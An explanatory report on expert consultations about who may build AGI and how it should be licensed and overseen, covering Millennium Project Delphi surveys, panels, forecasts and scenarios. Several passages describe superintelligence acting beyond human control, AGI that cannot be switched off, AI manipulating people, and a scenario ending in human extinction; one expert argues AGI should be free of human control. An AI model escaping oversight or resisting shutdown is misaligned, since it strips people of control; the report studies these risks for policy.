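# Expert consultations on who may create AGI and how it should be licensed and overseen

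## What are experts being asked to decide about AGI, and why ask them now?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems about as well as people can, or better. People disagree about whether it already exists, and no international agreement specifically covers it. Since 2022, several groups have asked experts how governments should handle its arrival: who may build it, on what conditions, and under whose supervision. The Millennium Project, a think tank with more than 70 local groups around the world, ran the largest study focused on AGI itself. Its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, led the study and later chaired an expert panel on AGI for the council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly.

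### Narrow, general and super

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), which covers the survey phase of the study, sorts AI into three kinds. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) has limited purposes and includes both tools that diagnose cancer and generative AI that answers questions and writes code. AGI is a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, with strategies as good as a human's or better. Given an objective, it could query data sources, phone people and rewrite its own software to gain an ability it lacked. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets its own goals and acts outside human control, in ways people cannot understand.

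AGI and ASI therefore differ in who sets their goals. Humans set them for an AGI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, which Glenn wrote in 2023 as input to the European Union's research planning. Much of the case for regulation depends on this difference, because Glenn expects ASI to grow out of AGI, perhaps without anyone noticing. AGI would then be the last stage at which people could still set the terms. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn likens the three kinds of AI to a child, a teenager and an adult, and argues that parents who want a good adult have to work on the passage into adolescence.

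The definition is also needed to decide which systems require a licence, which in these consultations means a national authority's permission to develop or operate an AGI on stated conditions. Human-level performance is a poor test by itself because, as Glenn pointed out in 2023, narrow systems had already overtaken people at chess, protein folding and lip reading. Self-modification matters more to a licensing authority, since a system that rewrites its own code may soon stop matching the version an inspector approved.

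The border between narrow and general AI has moved even within Glenn's own work. In February 2023 he described narrow AI as software with a single specific purpose, and discussed ChatGPT under a heading about the grey area between narrow and general. In April 2024 the Millennium Project counted generative AI as narrow. By late 2025 the grey area covered AI agents and general-purpose AI. A developer who wanted to know how close a product was to needing a licence would have got a different answer from each text.

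*Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a May 2026 slide briefing for the former Assembly presidents, split AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and "by this definition, some say we have achieved AGI". Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively. Glenn put it two to five years away and warned that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off. Later AGI is the transition to a superintelligence beyond human control. The AGI in the 2024 report looks most like mid AGI because it can edit its own code. The experts in that survey were therefore rating rules for a kind of system that, by Glenn's estimate, nobody has built yet.

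Four months later, OpenAI's president joined those who say AGI is here. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that when the company released the model in September 2026, Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). A licensing law built on that wording might well cover Astra today. Under the Millennium Project's wording, a regulator would first have to establish whether Astra edits its own code, and even this test is imprecise. OpenAI said other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. The Millennium Project's definition doesn't settle whether that counts as AI rewriting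 itself or as engineers using better tools.

Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as proof that the word had become a marketing term. The term can stay vague while it has no legal consequences, but a licensing system would attach consequences to it again and give every developer a reason to argue that its product falls just short of AGI.

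### Four separate decisions

The Millennium Project wants regulations for how AGI is "created, licensed, used, and governed". These are four separate decisions, and an expert can have a firm view on one without having a view on another.

The first question is who may build an AGI. The options experts have considered include a limited number of computing centres under international supervision and a decentralised network that no one owns. The second is what a developer must show to get a licence, such as evidence of safety or secure premises. The third is how to check a system in use. Glenn has argued since 2023 that an AGI audit would have to run continuously, unlike an annual financial audit, because the system can keep rewriting its code. The fourth is which institution should be responsible for all this. It could be a national regulator, a new UN agency, a set of existing international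 bodies, or a mixed body in which companies, academics and civil society sit beside governments.

In the study's main design, a national authority licenses AGI systems and a UN agency certifies the national licensing procedure. Certification here means approving that procedure, although the word usually means approving an AI system itself. The survey questions about this design covered only nonmilitary AGI, so the design would not apply to a system that an army builds for itself.

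No licensing system for AGI exists yet, and OpenAI needed no licence to release Astra, which OpenAI's president calls AGI. Constantin reported that, at the time of the release, the US government's review of new models was voluntary and expressly did not include any power to approve them in advance, while the European Commission could use its powers to evaluate a model only once it was on the market.

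### The lead-time argument

The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) gives the organisers' reasons for consulting experts about a technology whose existence is in dispute. Glenn's paper of the same year gives them at more length.

1. Superintelligence could develop out of AGI without human awareness, so people can influence it only through the conditions they set for AGI.
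2. Those conditions must be in force before AGI exists, because afterwards AGI would change faster than regulators could follow.
3. Governments need about ten years to reach international agreements, design a governance system and begin to run it.
4. Some of the people working on AGI think it could arrive within ten years.
5. Work on governance should therefore begin now.

The case for asking now depends mostly on the ten-year figure, which is a judgement with no calculation behind it. Glenn also allowed for "ten, twenty, or more years" to create and ratify a treaty and set up the system. In a later essay, he compares the problem to global warming, a danger governments have known about for decades without creating an international system able to turn it around. Scholars of regulation call this general difficulty the pacing problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and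 colleagues, 2025) describes how laws that take several years to enact struggle to keep up with innovation.

But the time this work takes depends on what governments are trying to set up. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the industry-funded regulator that polices Wall Street brokers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted it running within "months", with leading developers at first sharing their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Because other countries don't have to ratify a voluntary national body, setting up voluntary testing should take far less than the ten years that is plausible for a worldwide treaty with an agency to apply it.

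One objection to early rules is that they will stifle development. Glenn replied in 2023 that this overestimates how quickly international management could begin, since developers would have ten years or more before anyone could enforce rules. But he also insists that the rules must be in place before AGI arrives, and both claims can hold only if AGI takes longer to arrive than an enforceable treaty. If AGI arrives within ten years, the rules will be too late to shape its development. His reply also doesn't address national rules, which a single government could adopt sooner and which could slow developers down.

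The other complaint is that early rules will lock in the wrong target. Hassabis argued in October 2026 against writing rules before people understand the technology better, saying that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). In diplomacy, a version of this complaint is that new UN mechanisms are premature until someone shows where the existing agencies fall short. Glenn, in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, calls this short-sighted because licensing systems and a UN agency might take years to create, and nothing holds back the race in the meantime.

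Each side is right about half of what Ojanen and colleagues call the classic Collingridge dilemma, in which the risks of a technology are hard to forecast until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to regulate. European legislators have tried to ease this dilemma with "technology-neutral" law, which governs uses and effects and avoids naming particular techniques. A licence for AGI cannot easily follow that model because it has to single out one class of system. The border between narrow and general AI keeps shifting, so a statute drafted in 2023 might have covered the wrong systems.

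But the conclusion of the 2023 argument was only that it would be wise to begin exploring governance approaches and how well they might work. Studying options early carries little of the risk that Hassabis has in mind, while enacting them into law early carries much more and gets much less support from the lead-time argument.

### How soon might AGI come?

The fourth step of the argument, that AGI may come within ten years, needs updating. In 2023 Glenn reported forecasts ranging from "within ten years" to never. By late 2026 the heads of leading companies trying to build AGI were speaking of a few years at most. Brockman thinks AGI has arrived. Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, said in October that he expected it in two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. Kanchwala also cites Dario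 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in January 2025 gave two to three years for AI that outdoes nearly everyone at nearly every task. Kanchwala adds that the definitions differ and that agreement on a number does not make it right.

Outside panels expect AGI to take much longer to arrive, at least under a more demanding definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that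 such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they make it look nearer than the experts think it is. Multiplying the medians together gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. But the panel may underestimate the pace of progress. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

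A ten-year process that began today would finish around the end of 2036, seven or eight years too late for Hassabis's forecast and more than a decade before the panel's median. Long timelines weaken the case for hurrying but don't remove it, because a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039 is still substantial. Short timelines make action more urgent, but a ten-year process can't be completed in three years. Anyone who believes Hassabis's dates therefore needs measures faster than a treaty, whether or not a treaty follows. Glenn partly concedes this when he writes that political leaders would have to act "with expediency never before witnessed".

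### Who has been consulted

The consultations differ in size and method. For the first phase of its study, The Millennium Project (2023) interviewed about 25 people and documented the views of another 30, including Sam Altman, whose views came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. The second phase used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) adds the third phase, a set of scenarios. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists the members of the panel that Glenn chaired for the former Assembly presidents.

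Other consultations covered AI more broadly. Ojanen and colleagues asked about European AI policy, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 kinds of risk. The UN General Assembly also set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

| Consultation | Date | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Project study, Phase 1 | Published 2023 | 55 AGI leaders from the US, China, the UK, the EU, Canada and Russia | 22 questions, put in interviews or matched to statements already on record |
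| Millennium Project study, Phase 2 | November–December 2023 | 338 people from 65 countries signed in; 229 gave at least one answer | Real-Time Delphi |
| Ojanen and colleagues | Mid-2024 | 29 European AI experts | Two-round Policy Delphi |
| Council of Presidents panel | Reported May 2025 | Glenn and eight other experts | Expert panel |
| UN Scientific Panel | Set up August 2025 | 40 members | Scientific panel |
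| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 international AI experts | Three-round Delphi |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Repeated forecasting survey |
| Millennium Project study, Phase 3 | Published 2026 | Five authors | Five scenarios to 2035 |

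## How do Delphi surveys, expert panels and scenarios work?

Groups have used Delphi surveys, appointed panels and scenarios to consult experts about AGI. A Delphi survey produces ratings and the reasons for them. An appointed panel produces a text that its members are willing to sign, and a scenario is a story about one possible future.

### The classic Delphi

In a classic Delphi, an organiser recruits a panel of experts and sends everyone the same questionnaire. The panellists answer separately, usually with a number and a written reason. The organiser then sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again. According to Ojanen and colleagues, the purpose is to distil the panel's judgements into an impartial consensus or forecast.

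The 2025 survey of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues followed this pattern closely. In each of three rounds, the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw their peers' responses and could change their earlier ratings. Repeated rounds help to separate real disagreement from confusion over terms. Two experts who understand a term differently may give opposite ratings although they expect the same events, and a second round gives them a chance to notice. If they still disagree once the definitions are clear, they probably expect different events.

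*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists slowness and expert dropout as traditional limitations of the Delphi method. It also cites a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues, which covered 13 Delphi studies of AI futures from the decade to 2024. Their subjects included health care, manufacturing and the growth of AI capabilities. Governance has had much less attention. Ojanen and colleagues knew of very few Delphi studies, if any, on specific mechanisms for governing AI.

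### The Real-Time Delphi

A Real-Time Delphi has a deadline instead of rounds. For Phase 2 of its AGI study, the Millennium Project kept one online questionnaire open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. During that time, participants could return as often as they liked to read other people's comments and edit their own.

The Millennium Project's public invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), sought international lawyers, ethicists, futurists and politicians as well as AGI experts. Two sets of questions were more technical and two concerned international institutions. The organisers told respondents to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with, so different percentages in the results may reflect different groups of people. They promised to list respondents in the final report unless they objected, but to keep each answer anonymous unless the respondent had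 signed it.

The organisers drew the questions from the Phase 1 interviews and statements. Participants could comment on everything and, in one question, describe a governance model of their own, but they could rate only the proposals the organisers had chosen. An expert who thought none of these proposals addressed the real issue could give them low ratings or write a comment, but the comment would not be counted in any percentage.

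Dropping the rounds saved time, since the whole survey took less than seven weeks, but it makes feedback uneven. In a classic Delphi, everyone sees the same summary before answering again. In a Real-Time Delphi, someone who logs in on the first day finds hardly any comments, someone who logs in on the last day finds nearly all of them, and neither has to come back. The format works as a Delphi only to the extent that people return and reconsider, because a participant who answers only once has filled in an ordinary questionnaire.

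The Millennium Project still uses the format. Di Berardo (2026) announced in *Deadline extended* that its current survey, on AGI and social coherence, will stay open until 31 December 2026, and invited existing participants to log back in and revise their answers. Calleo and Pilla's "Real-Time AI Delphi" uses generative models to help build consensus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this method as a possible remedy for long time frames and dropout.

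A language model that summarises experts' comments could influence which arguments the panel notices, as could a human editor. The Millennium Project's staff "distilled" the comments in their survey. Saeri and colleagues used language models to help summarise their experts' comments and checked the output themselves.

### The Policy Delphi

Consensus is a sensible goal when a question has a right answer, such as the year in which something will happen. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a UN agency should certify national licences, because they want different things. Turoff set out the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions of this kind. It is meant to bring out the full range of options and the assumptions behind them, so the organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree.

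Experts in a Policy Delphi can also rate several qualities of the same proposal. In the first round of their 2024 survey, Ojanen and colleagues asked experts to rate separately how probable and how desirable a development was. With a single rating, researchers could not distinguish a policy that experts want but think unlikely from one they expect but don't want.

The researchers tested their questions at a roundtable in Brussels in October 2023, and in April 2024 invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 took part in both. The researchers used the first questionnaire to find the issues that divided people most, and the second to examine specific policy options. They dropped ranking questions after the first round because respondents objected that many of the options were equally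 important.

They also broke with normal Delphi practice by letting new experts join in the second round and by sending back only general findings from the first. They did not ask anyone to reconsider an earlier answer. This suits a search for options, but it leaves out the step that is meant to improve people's judgement. Most of the agreement among the experts in that survey existed before it began.

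### What anonymity and feedback change

People in a meeting tend to defer to the most eminent person present and to avoid being the only one to object. Anonymity should weaken both tendencies, which Saeri and colleagues call status and conformity effects. It also makes it easier for people to change their minds, because nobody else knows who has done so.

Readers of an anonymous survey can't discount the answers of people with something to gain. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argue that reporting only aggregated answers limits the influence of individual interests. Aggregation does limit the influence of any one person's interest, but not of an interest that many panellists share. Anonymity is also rarely complete. Ojanen and colleagues kept their respondents unaware of one another, but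 had to know who had answered twice.

Experts can learn new arguments from feedback, but they also learn where the majority stands, and some will move towards the majority view just because most others hold it. Saeri and colleagues call this premature convergence, and rely on revision over several rounds to distinguish it from stable consensus. Written reasons may also help, since an expert who was persuaded by an argument can usually name it.

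Comments can also reveal a flawed question. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems on a scale of harms that had no category for AI systems. Several experts commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. The definitions experts are given can also affect their ratings. The Millennium Project's invitation defined AGI without mentioning the ability to edit its own code, which the final report's definition includes. An expert relying only on the invitation's definition would have had less reason to rate continuous audit highly.

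### Asking once, or appointing a panel

A one-off agreement survey is simpler than a Delphi. Researchers send out a list of statements, each person marks agreement or disagreement once, and the researchers report the share who chose each answer. Such a survey is cheap, can reach many people, and keeps each person's answers independent of everyone else's, but respondents don't find out if they misread a question. The Millennium Project also runs a similar survey on the online platform Polis, where participants vote on short statements and can see areas of agreement and division as the votes come in.

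One-off surveys are hard to compare over time. In a survey published in 2016, Müller and Bostrom found that AI researchers gave roughly even odds of human-level AI by the middle of the century, and later surveys have produced earlier dates. But if each survey reaches different people, the average may shift only because the sample has changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel questions the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see who has changed their mind.

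An appointed panel uses discussion instead of ratings. An institution chooses a chair, the chair or the institution chooses the members, and the members argue over drafts until they have a text they can all accept. For the Council of Presidents panel, the former Assembly presidents left it to Glenn to form the group. The other members took part in their personal capacities, so the text doesn't commit their governments or employers.

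Panels are better than surveys at making proposals fit together. Survey participants can give the highest rating to two incompatible rules without having to choose between them. A drafting panel has to choose, or find wording vague enough to avoid the choice. Readers of the finished text can seldom tell which the panel did, or how strongly each member felt. Panels also bring back status effects, because members know who is speaking.

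Because the panel had so few members, the choice of people mattered much more than it does in a large survey. The panel overlapped with the Millennium Project's study. Glenn led both and wrote one of the scenarios. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, sat on the panel and was one of the 55 people whose views the study collected in Phase 1. Mariana Todorova, who wrote another scenario, was also on the panel. Where the panel and the study agree, this is partly because they drew on the same people.

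### How ratings become headlines

A survey with hundreds of responses has to summarise the answers to each question in one or two numbers, and the choice of number can reverse the result. Suppose 100 experts give each of two rules for AGI a score out of 10. For rule A, 40 experts give a 10, 15 give a 9, five give a 6 and 40 give a 2. For rule B, 20 give a 9 and 80 give an 8. Rule A has the higher median (9 against 8), but rule B has the higher mean (8.2 against 6.45).

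| Measure | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rating share (9 or 10) | 55% | 20% |
| Mean | 6.45 | 8.2 |
| Median | 9 | 8 |
| Share giving 8 or more | 55% | 100% |

The mean for rule A is (40×10 + 15×9 + 5×6 + 40×2) ÷ 100 = 6.45, and for rule B it is (20×9 + 80×8) ÷ 100 = 8.2. Rule B therefore has a clearly higher mean, even though rule A has a clearly larger share of top ratings. The median, which is the middle rating when all 100 are lined up in order, is also higher for rule A, but it doesn't show that two in five experts think the rule is nearly worthless.

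The Millennium Project ranked its proposed rules by top-rating share, which would put rule A first. This measure is useful for finding rules that many people consider essential, but it counts an 8 and a 2 the same way, so it doesn't show whether the remaining experts mildly support a rule or would fight it. A treaty needs the consent of governments that may dislike it, so the size of the opposition matters at least as much as the enthusiasm. Anyone using top-rating share to assess rules for a treaty would also want to see the low ratings.

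For its five models of global governance, the Millennium Project used a different measure, the share of participants who rated a model's effectiveness as high or very high. The percentages for rules and models therefore measure different things, even though they come from the same survey.

Other researchers set a threshold and call anything above it a consensus. Ojanen and colleagues combined the two answers at each end of a five-point scale, such as "undesirable" and "very undesirable". A combined share above 80% counted as high consensus, above 70% as medium and above 60% as low. They took these thresholds from an earlier study by Meskell and colleagues, and other values would have been just as defensible. If ratings of 8 or more count as support, rule B has a high consensus and rule A has none, but if only 9 and 10 count, neither rule has one.

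Thresholds also make small differences look large when the panel is small. With 22 answers, the number in Ojanen and colleagues' first round, a low consensus requires 14 people and a high consensus requires 18, only four more. Dropouts can also make agreement appear to grow. If half of the 40 opponents of rule A left before a second round, its top-rating share would rise from 55% to 69% even if no expert changed their mind.

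Saeri and colleagues reported mean probabilities. Each expert spread 100% across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the published chance of catastrophe is the average probability they assigned to the top level. An average of 10% could come from a panel in which everyone says 10%, or from one in which a tenth of the experts are certain of catastrophe and the rest rule it out. The researchers then counted the risks with an average chance of catastrophe above 10%. They describe 10% as a reference level with no objective standing, and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. They add that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against how often such events happen.

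### What scenarios are for

A survey can show that experts support a rule, but not who would adopt it, who would evade it or what would happen next. A scenario writer has to decide all of that. Scenarios have several uses, and a reader needs to know which one is intended.

Some scenarios are designed to test policies. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, presents five, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. They differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control the most advanced systems. CFG drew on earlier scenario projects and consulted experts to test its assumptions, and it says the scenarios are not predictions. A policymaker can test a proposed law against all five to see where it would fail.

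Other scenarios are forecasts written as stories. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues, some of whom had worked on *AI 2027*, describe the future they recommend, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public.

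Details make a scenario less likely to come true as written, however convincing the story is. If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. A scenario can still show how a plausible rule might fail or how a bad situation might get worse.

### The five scenarios of Phase 3

The Millennium Project planned its scenarios as the last stage of its study, drawing on the issues collected in Phase 1 and the ratings of possible rules and institutions from Phase 2. The Millennium Project (2024) announced in July 2024 that five people had written first drafts: the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, Todorova, the futurists David Wood and José Cordeiro, and Glenn. All five scenarios run to 2035, and together they were meant to illustrate a range "from failure to success". After peer review, the Millennium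 Project (2026) released them in August 2026 as the final part of its book on the study.

*Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (Di Berardo, 2026) lists the scenario titles with the kind of governance each scenario explores.

| Scenario | Governance |
|---|---|
| Humanity Gets Lucky | Proactive international cooperation |
| ASI Awakens | Decentralised models |
| Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister | Institutions evolve and integrate rights |
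| UN AGI Governance | A structured, multi-level system led by the UN |
| Too Little, Too Late | Institutions fail across the board |

Two of these resemble models that the survey participants had already rated: a UN agency working with other international bodies, and a decentralised AGI that nobody owns. Judging by their titles, "Robotto-san" (roughly Japanese for "Mr Robot") may end with an AI at the head of a government, and "ASI Awakens" with the arrival of superintelligence. "Humanity Gets Lucky" is about cooperation, and its title may mean that its author thinks cooperation alone would not have been enough.

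The failure scenario has the clearest ending. In *Dateline*, Wood (2024) published a story in June, a few weeks before the Millennium Project announced the first drafts. Its first part is called "Too little, too late", so the story is very probably an early version of the scenario. The narrator is an isolated AI that has outlived humanity and is running out of power on 1 January 2036.

In Wood's story, governments ignore a series of warnings. Some are real, such as the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft. Others are invented, including an engineered virus that kills nearly a billion people in 2028. A UN assembly on AI in 2025 achieves little because delegates talk only about present-day harms, which suits the people who want superintelligence as fast as possible. Later the climate tips into a new state, and countries fight over attempts to repair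 it with AI. Malware knocks out communications, and nuclear weapons launch because they depend on faulty AI systems in ways nobody had understood.

In Wood's story, licensing exists but doesn't help. A coalition of safety advocates collects signatures on several pledges, including one that an independent licensing body should audit advanced AI systems before release and another that work on remote shutdown mechanisms should continue. Many politicians sign without meaning it, and violations have no consequences. The most secretive developers never join, and they have far more money than the coalition. This is a serious objection to ratings of licence conditions, because an expert can give a rule 10 out of 10 on the assumption that everyone will be subject to it.

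Wood also blames the distinction between narrow and general AI. In the story, different groups take responsibility for the safety of each, which weakens both efforts, and supposedly narrow systems turn out to be capable of surprising and dangerous behaviour. But in the Real-Time Delphi, 49% of respondents gave a 9 or 10 to clearly distinguishing the governance of AGI from that of narrow AI. The story describes a drawback of the distinction that the rating doesn't capture, though it doesn't prove those respondents wrong.

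Wood calls the scenario "self-unfulfilling", meaning he hopes it will help prevent what it describes. It is therefore more useful as a list of ways a licensing system could fail than as a prediction to check against events, as one could do with *AI 2027*.

### Workshops

The Millennium Project also takes its material to workshops, which its local groups, called nodes, organise around the world. The project's *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035* describes how an earlier study, on work and technology in 2050, used them. The organisers wrote three scenarios and took them to 29 national workshops, where participants proposed ways to deal with the problems in the scenarios. The organisers reduced the proposals to 90 actions, which a global panel then assessed. The current study of social coherence will use a similar process, in which workshop participants supply some of the proposals that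 experts later rate.

A workshop in the AGI study took place much earlier, on 19 September 2023, two months before the Real-Time Delphi opened. Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023), in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, presented the Phase 1 findings at the Finland Futures Research Centre to a discussion group organised by Maria Höyssä, an adviser to the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future. The questions for discussion included whether AGI should have rights and how to stop it from manipulating people with subliminal techniques.

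Several participants noted that the study's interviewees were overwhelmingly men and mostly from the United States or China, and wondered whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would see things differently. They asked for the answers to be broken down by background. One commenter challenged the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. Several countries already had atomic bombs when governments set up that agency, whereas the dangerous uses of AGI are still hypothetical and therefore harder to agree on.

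In the slides, Osmo Kuusi, a Finnish futures researcher, also proposed that the Helsinki node send a letter to the foreign ministry. The letter would have asked Finland to put global control of AI on the agenda of the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, and suggested a UN agency for AGI that the United States and China could chair together. A small meeting like this can't establish what Finns think, but its participants could question the choice of experts and the comparisons behind the proposals. People filling in a questionnaire built from those experts' answers have little opportunity to do so.

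## What did AGI leaders say when asked how to govern it?

In 2023, a steering committee for the first phase of the Millennium Project's study wrote 22 questions and drew up a list of 55 experts and thought leaders. Three questions were about how AGI might emerge, three about values, eight about governance, and seven about control. The last asked what else needed attention. The Phase 1 report, published that August, arranges the answers by question and contains no ratings or votes.

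### Who answered

About half of the 55 AGI leaders had given interviews by late June, according to the Millennium Project's *Transition to Artificial General Intelligence study update* (2023). Others sent written answers, and some, like Sam Altman, are represented only by statements found online. The entry for Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, comes from a paper he co-wrote about GPT-4, and one of the entries for the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comes from Twitter. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is on the list of 55, but the report has no answer under his name.

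Later accounts dropped these distinctions. The Millennium Project's *AGI Governance Phase 2 draft* (2024) says the questions "were submitted to 55 leading experts", and in August 2026 the project described all the views as coming from interviews. More accurately, the project consulted about half of the 55 and quoted the rest.

Participants could skip any question. The report has 31 answers to the first question, on how AGI might develop, but far fewer to the six questions that bear most directly on licensing and oversight.

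| Question | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Cooperation during an "arms race" | 15 |
| 8 | Options for governing AGI | 15 |
| 9 | Risks of trying to govern it | 6 |
| 12 | Trials that could inform a treaty | 7 |
| 15 | Enforcement powers | 7 |
| 17 | Values for continuous audits | 5 |

The 55 answers came from only 27 people, seven of whom gave 31 of them. The Millennium Project used the names of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates to publicise the report, but none of them is among the 27. Both Russian participants and three of the six Chinese participants are anonymous, which may have helped them speak freely but makes their expertise harder to judge.

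Some questions contained assumptions about the answer. Question 17 includes the premise that audits must be continuous and covers only the values behind them. In the list of interview questions, number 15 is about the powers "an international AGI treaty" would need, but the heading above the answers refers to "a UN Convention on AGI". Someone who answered the treaty version hasn't necessarily endorsed a UN convention.

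### Can rivals cooperate?

Irakli Beridze, who works on AI at the UN's crime and justice research institute, thought a workable agreement had to start at the UN and include the private sector. Everyone would have to trust its enforcement, so he wanted a verification mechanism and a new organisation able to certify and audit. He cited as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiators had brought in the chemical industry. An anonymous member of a Chinese technology association went further and wanted companies to have the same rights in the system as governments, because companies such as Microsoft and Google hold the most important AI, whereas governments largely control nuclear technology.

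Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, saw some chance of global coordination. He argued that authoritarian and democratic governments both fear losing control and that China had moved fastest on regulation, so it would probably negotiate. Rivals signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War because each side stood to lose more without them. Stuart Russell similarly argued that nobody benefits from winning the race to AGI unless it is safe everywhere.

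The anonymous respondent from the Russian Academy of Science thought serious global cooperation was impossible. The respondent believed that countries form coalitions only to counter other countries, and that the United States and China would do anything to keep their lead.

Bengio's and Russell's arguments work only if leaders believe that they could lose control of AGI. A government that expects to control it has a strong reason to race. An anonymous retired official from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, addressed this problem in the longest answer on cooperation. The first of the official's ten proposals was a shared body of evidence about the risk. Companies and governments would have to accept it as the best estimate available, even if it was uncertain.

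The official also suggested starting with national law where developers are most likely to build AGI. That might mean a law in the United States first, then an agreement between the United States and China, and eventually one among all countries. This is the most practical proposal on cooperation in the Phase 1 report, because a national law or a two-country agreement could take effect well before a worldwide treaty, for which Glenn allows ten years.

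Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, said companies have a commercial reason to want global rules, because without them 193 jurisdictions might each set their own requirements and developers might have to train their models differently for each one.

### From prohibition to no regulation at all

Bengio wanted national and international rules that go beyond voluntary guidelines. Independent auditors would assess the harm a system could cause, and riskier systems would get more scrutiny. Governments could restrict or prohibit the development of systems whose risk was unacceptable. He compared this with the regulation of medicines, transport and nuclear power. He also wanted work on AI safety and governance to take place in several highly secure laboratories under multinational oversight.

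Russell wanted to build part of the regulation into computer hardware. Chips would eventually run only code that was "certifiably safe", so developers couldn't run uncertified programs even if they ignored the law. This depends on someone being able to certify the code. Russell thought developers should have to prove that an AI's safety properties will survive as the system evolves, which matters for an AGI that edits its own code. If such proofs turned out to be too difficult, he would allow only simpler kinds of AI for which they are possible, such as systems that answer yes or no by sound logical or probabilistic inference. Applied strictly, his rule might therefore rule out AGI for some time.

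Ben Goertzel expected little from governments. He thought that they move too slowly for AI, that large companies would capture heavy regulation and use it to shut out competitors, and that intelligence agencies would ignore the rules. He preferred voluntary agreements among companies, universities and laboratories, which can change more quickly, but admitted that companies would break them when it suited them. In the end he relied on the good intentions of AI developers, whom he considered more ethical than their employers, and on decentralised AI that no company or government controls. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, a platform for decentralised AI, so he has a commercial interest in it.

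Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, thought existing regulatory efforts would do more harm than good and gave the EU's data protection law as an example. He said policymakers regulate technology they don't understand and listen to the people it threatens instead of those who make it. He didn't reject oversight, but he expected governments to use their own AI systems to deal with companies' systems, and to call in officials when something new came up, because any fixed law would wrongly forbid some things and wrongly allow others.

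David Kelley, of the company AGI Lab, opposed all regulation of AI. He thought that very little mattered more than achieving AGI as soon as possible, and that researchers should set up their own oversight without being legally required to. His objection was partly moral, because he believed that AGI systems should be free to develop their own values and that humans should not enslave them. Better-designed rules would not easily answer this objection, since even a licensing system that worked perfectly would restrict a being he thought deserved freedom.

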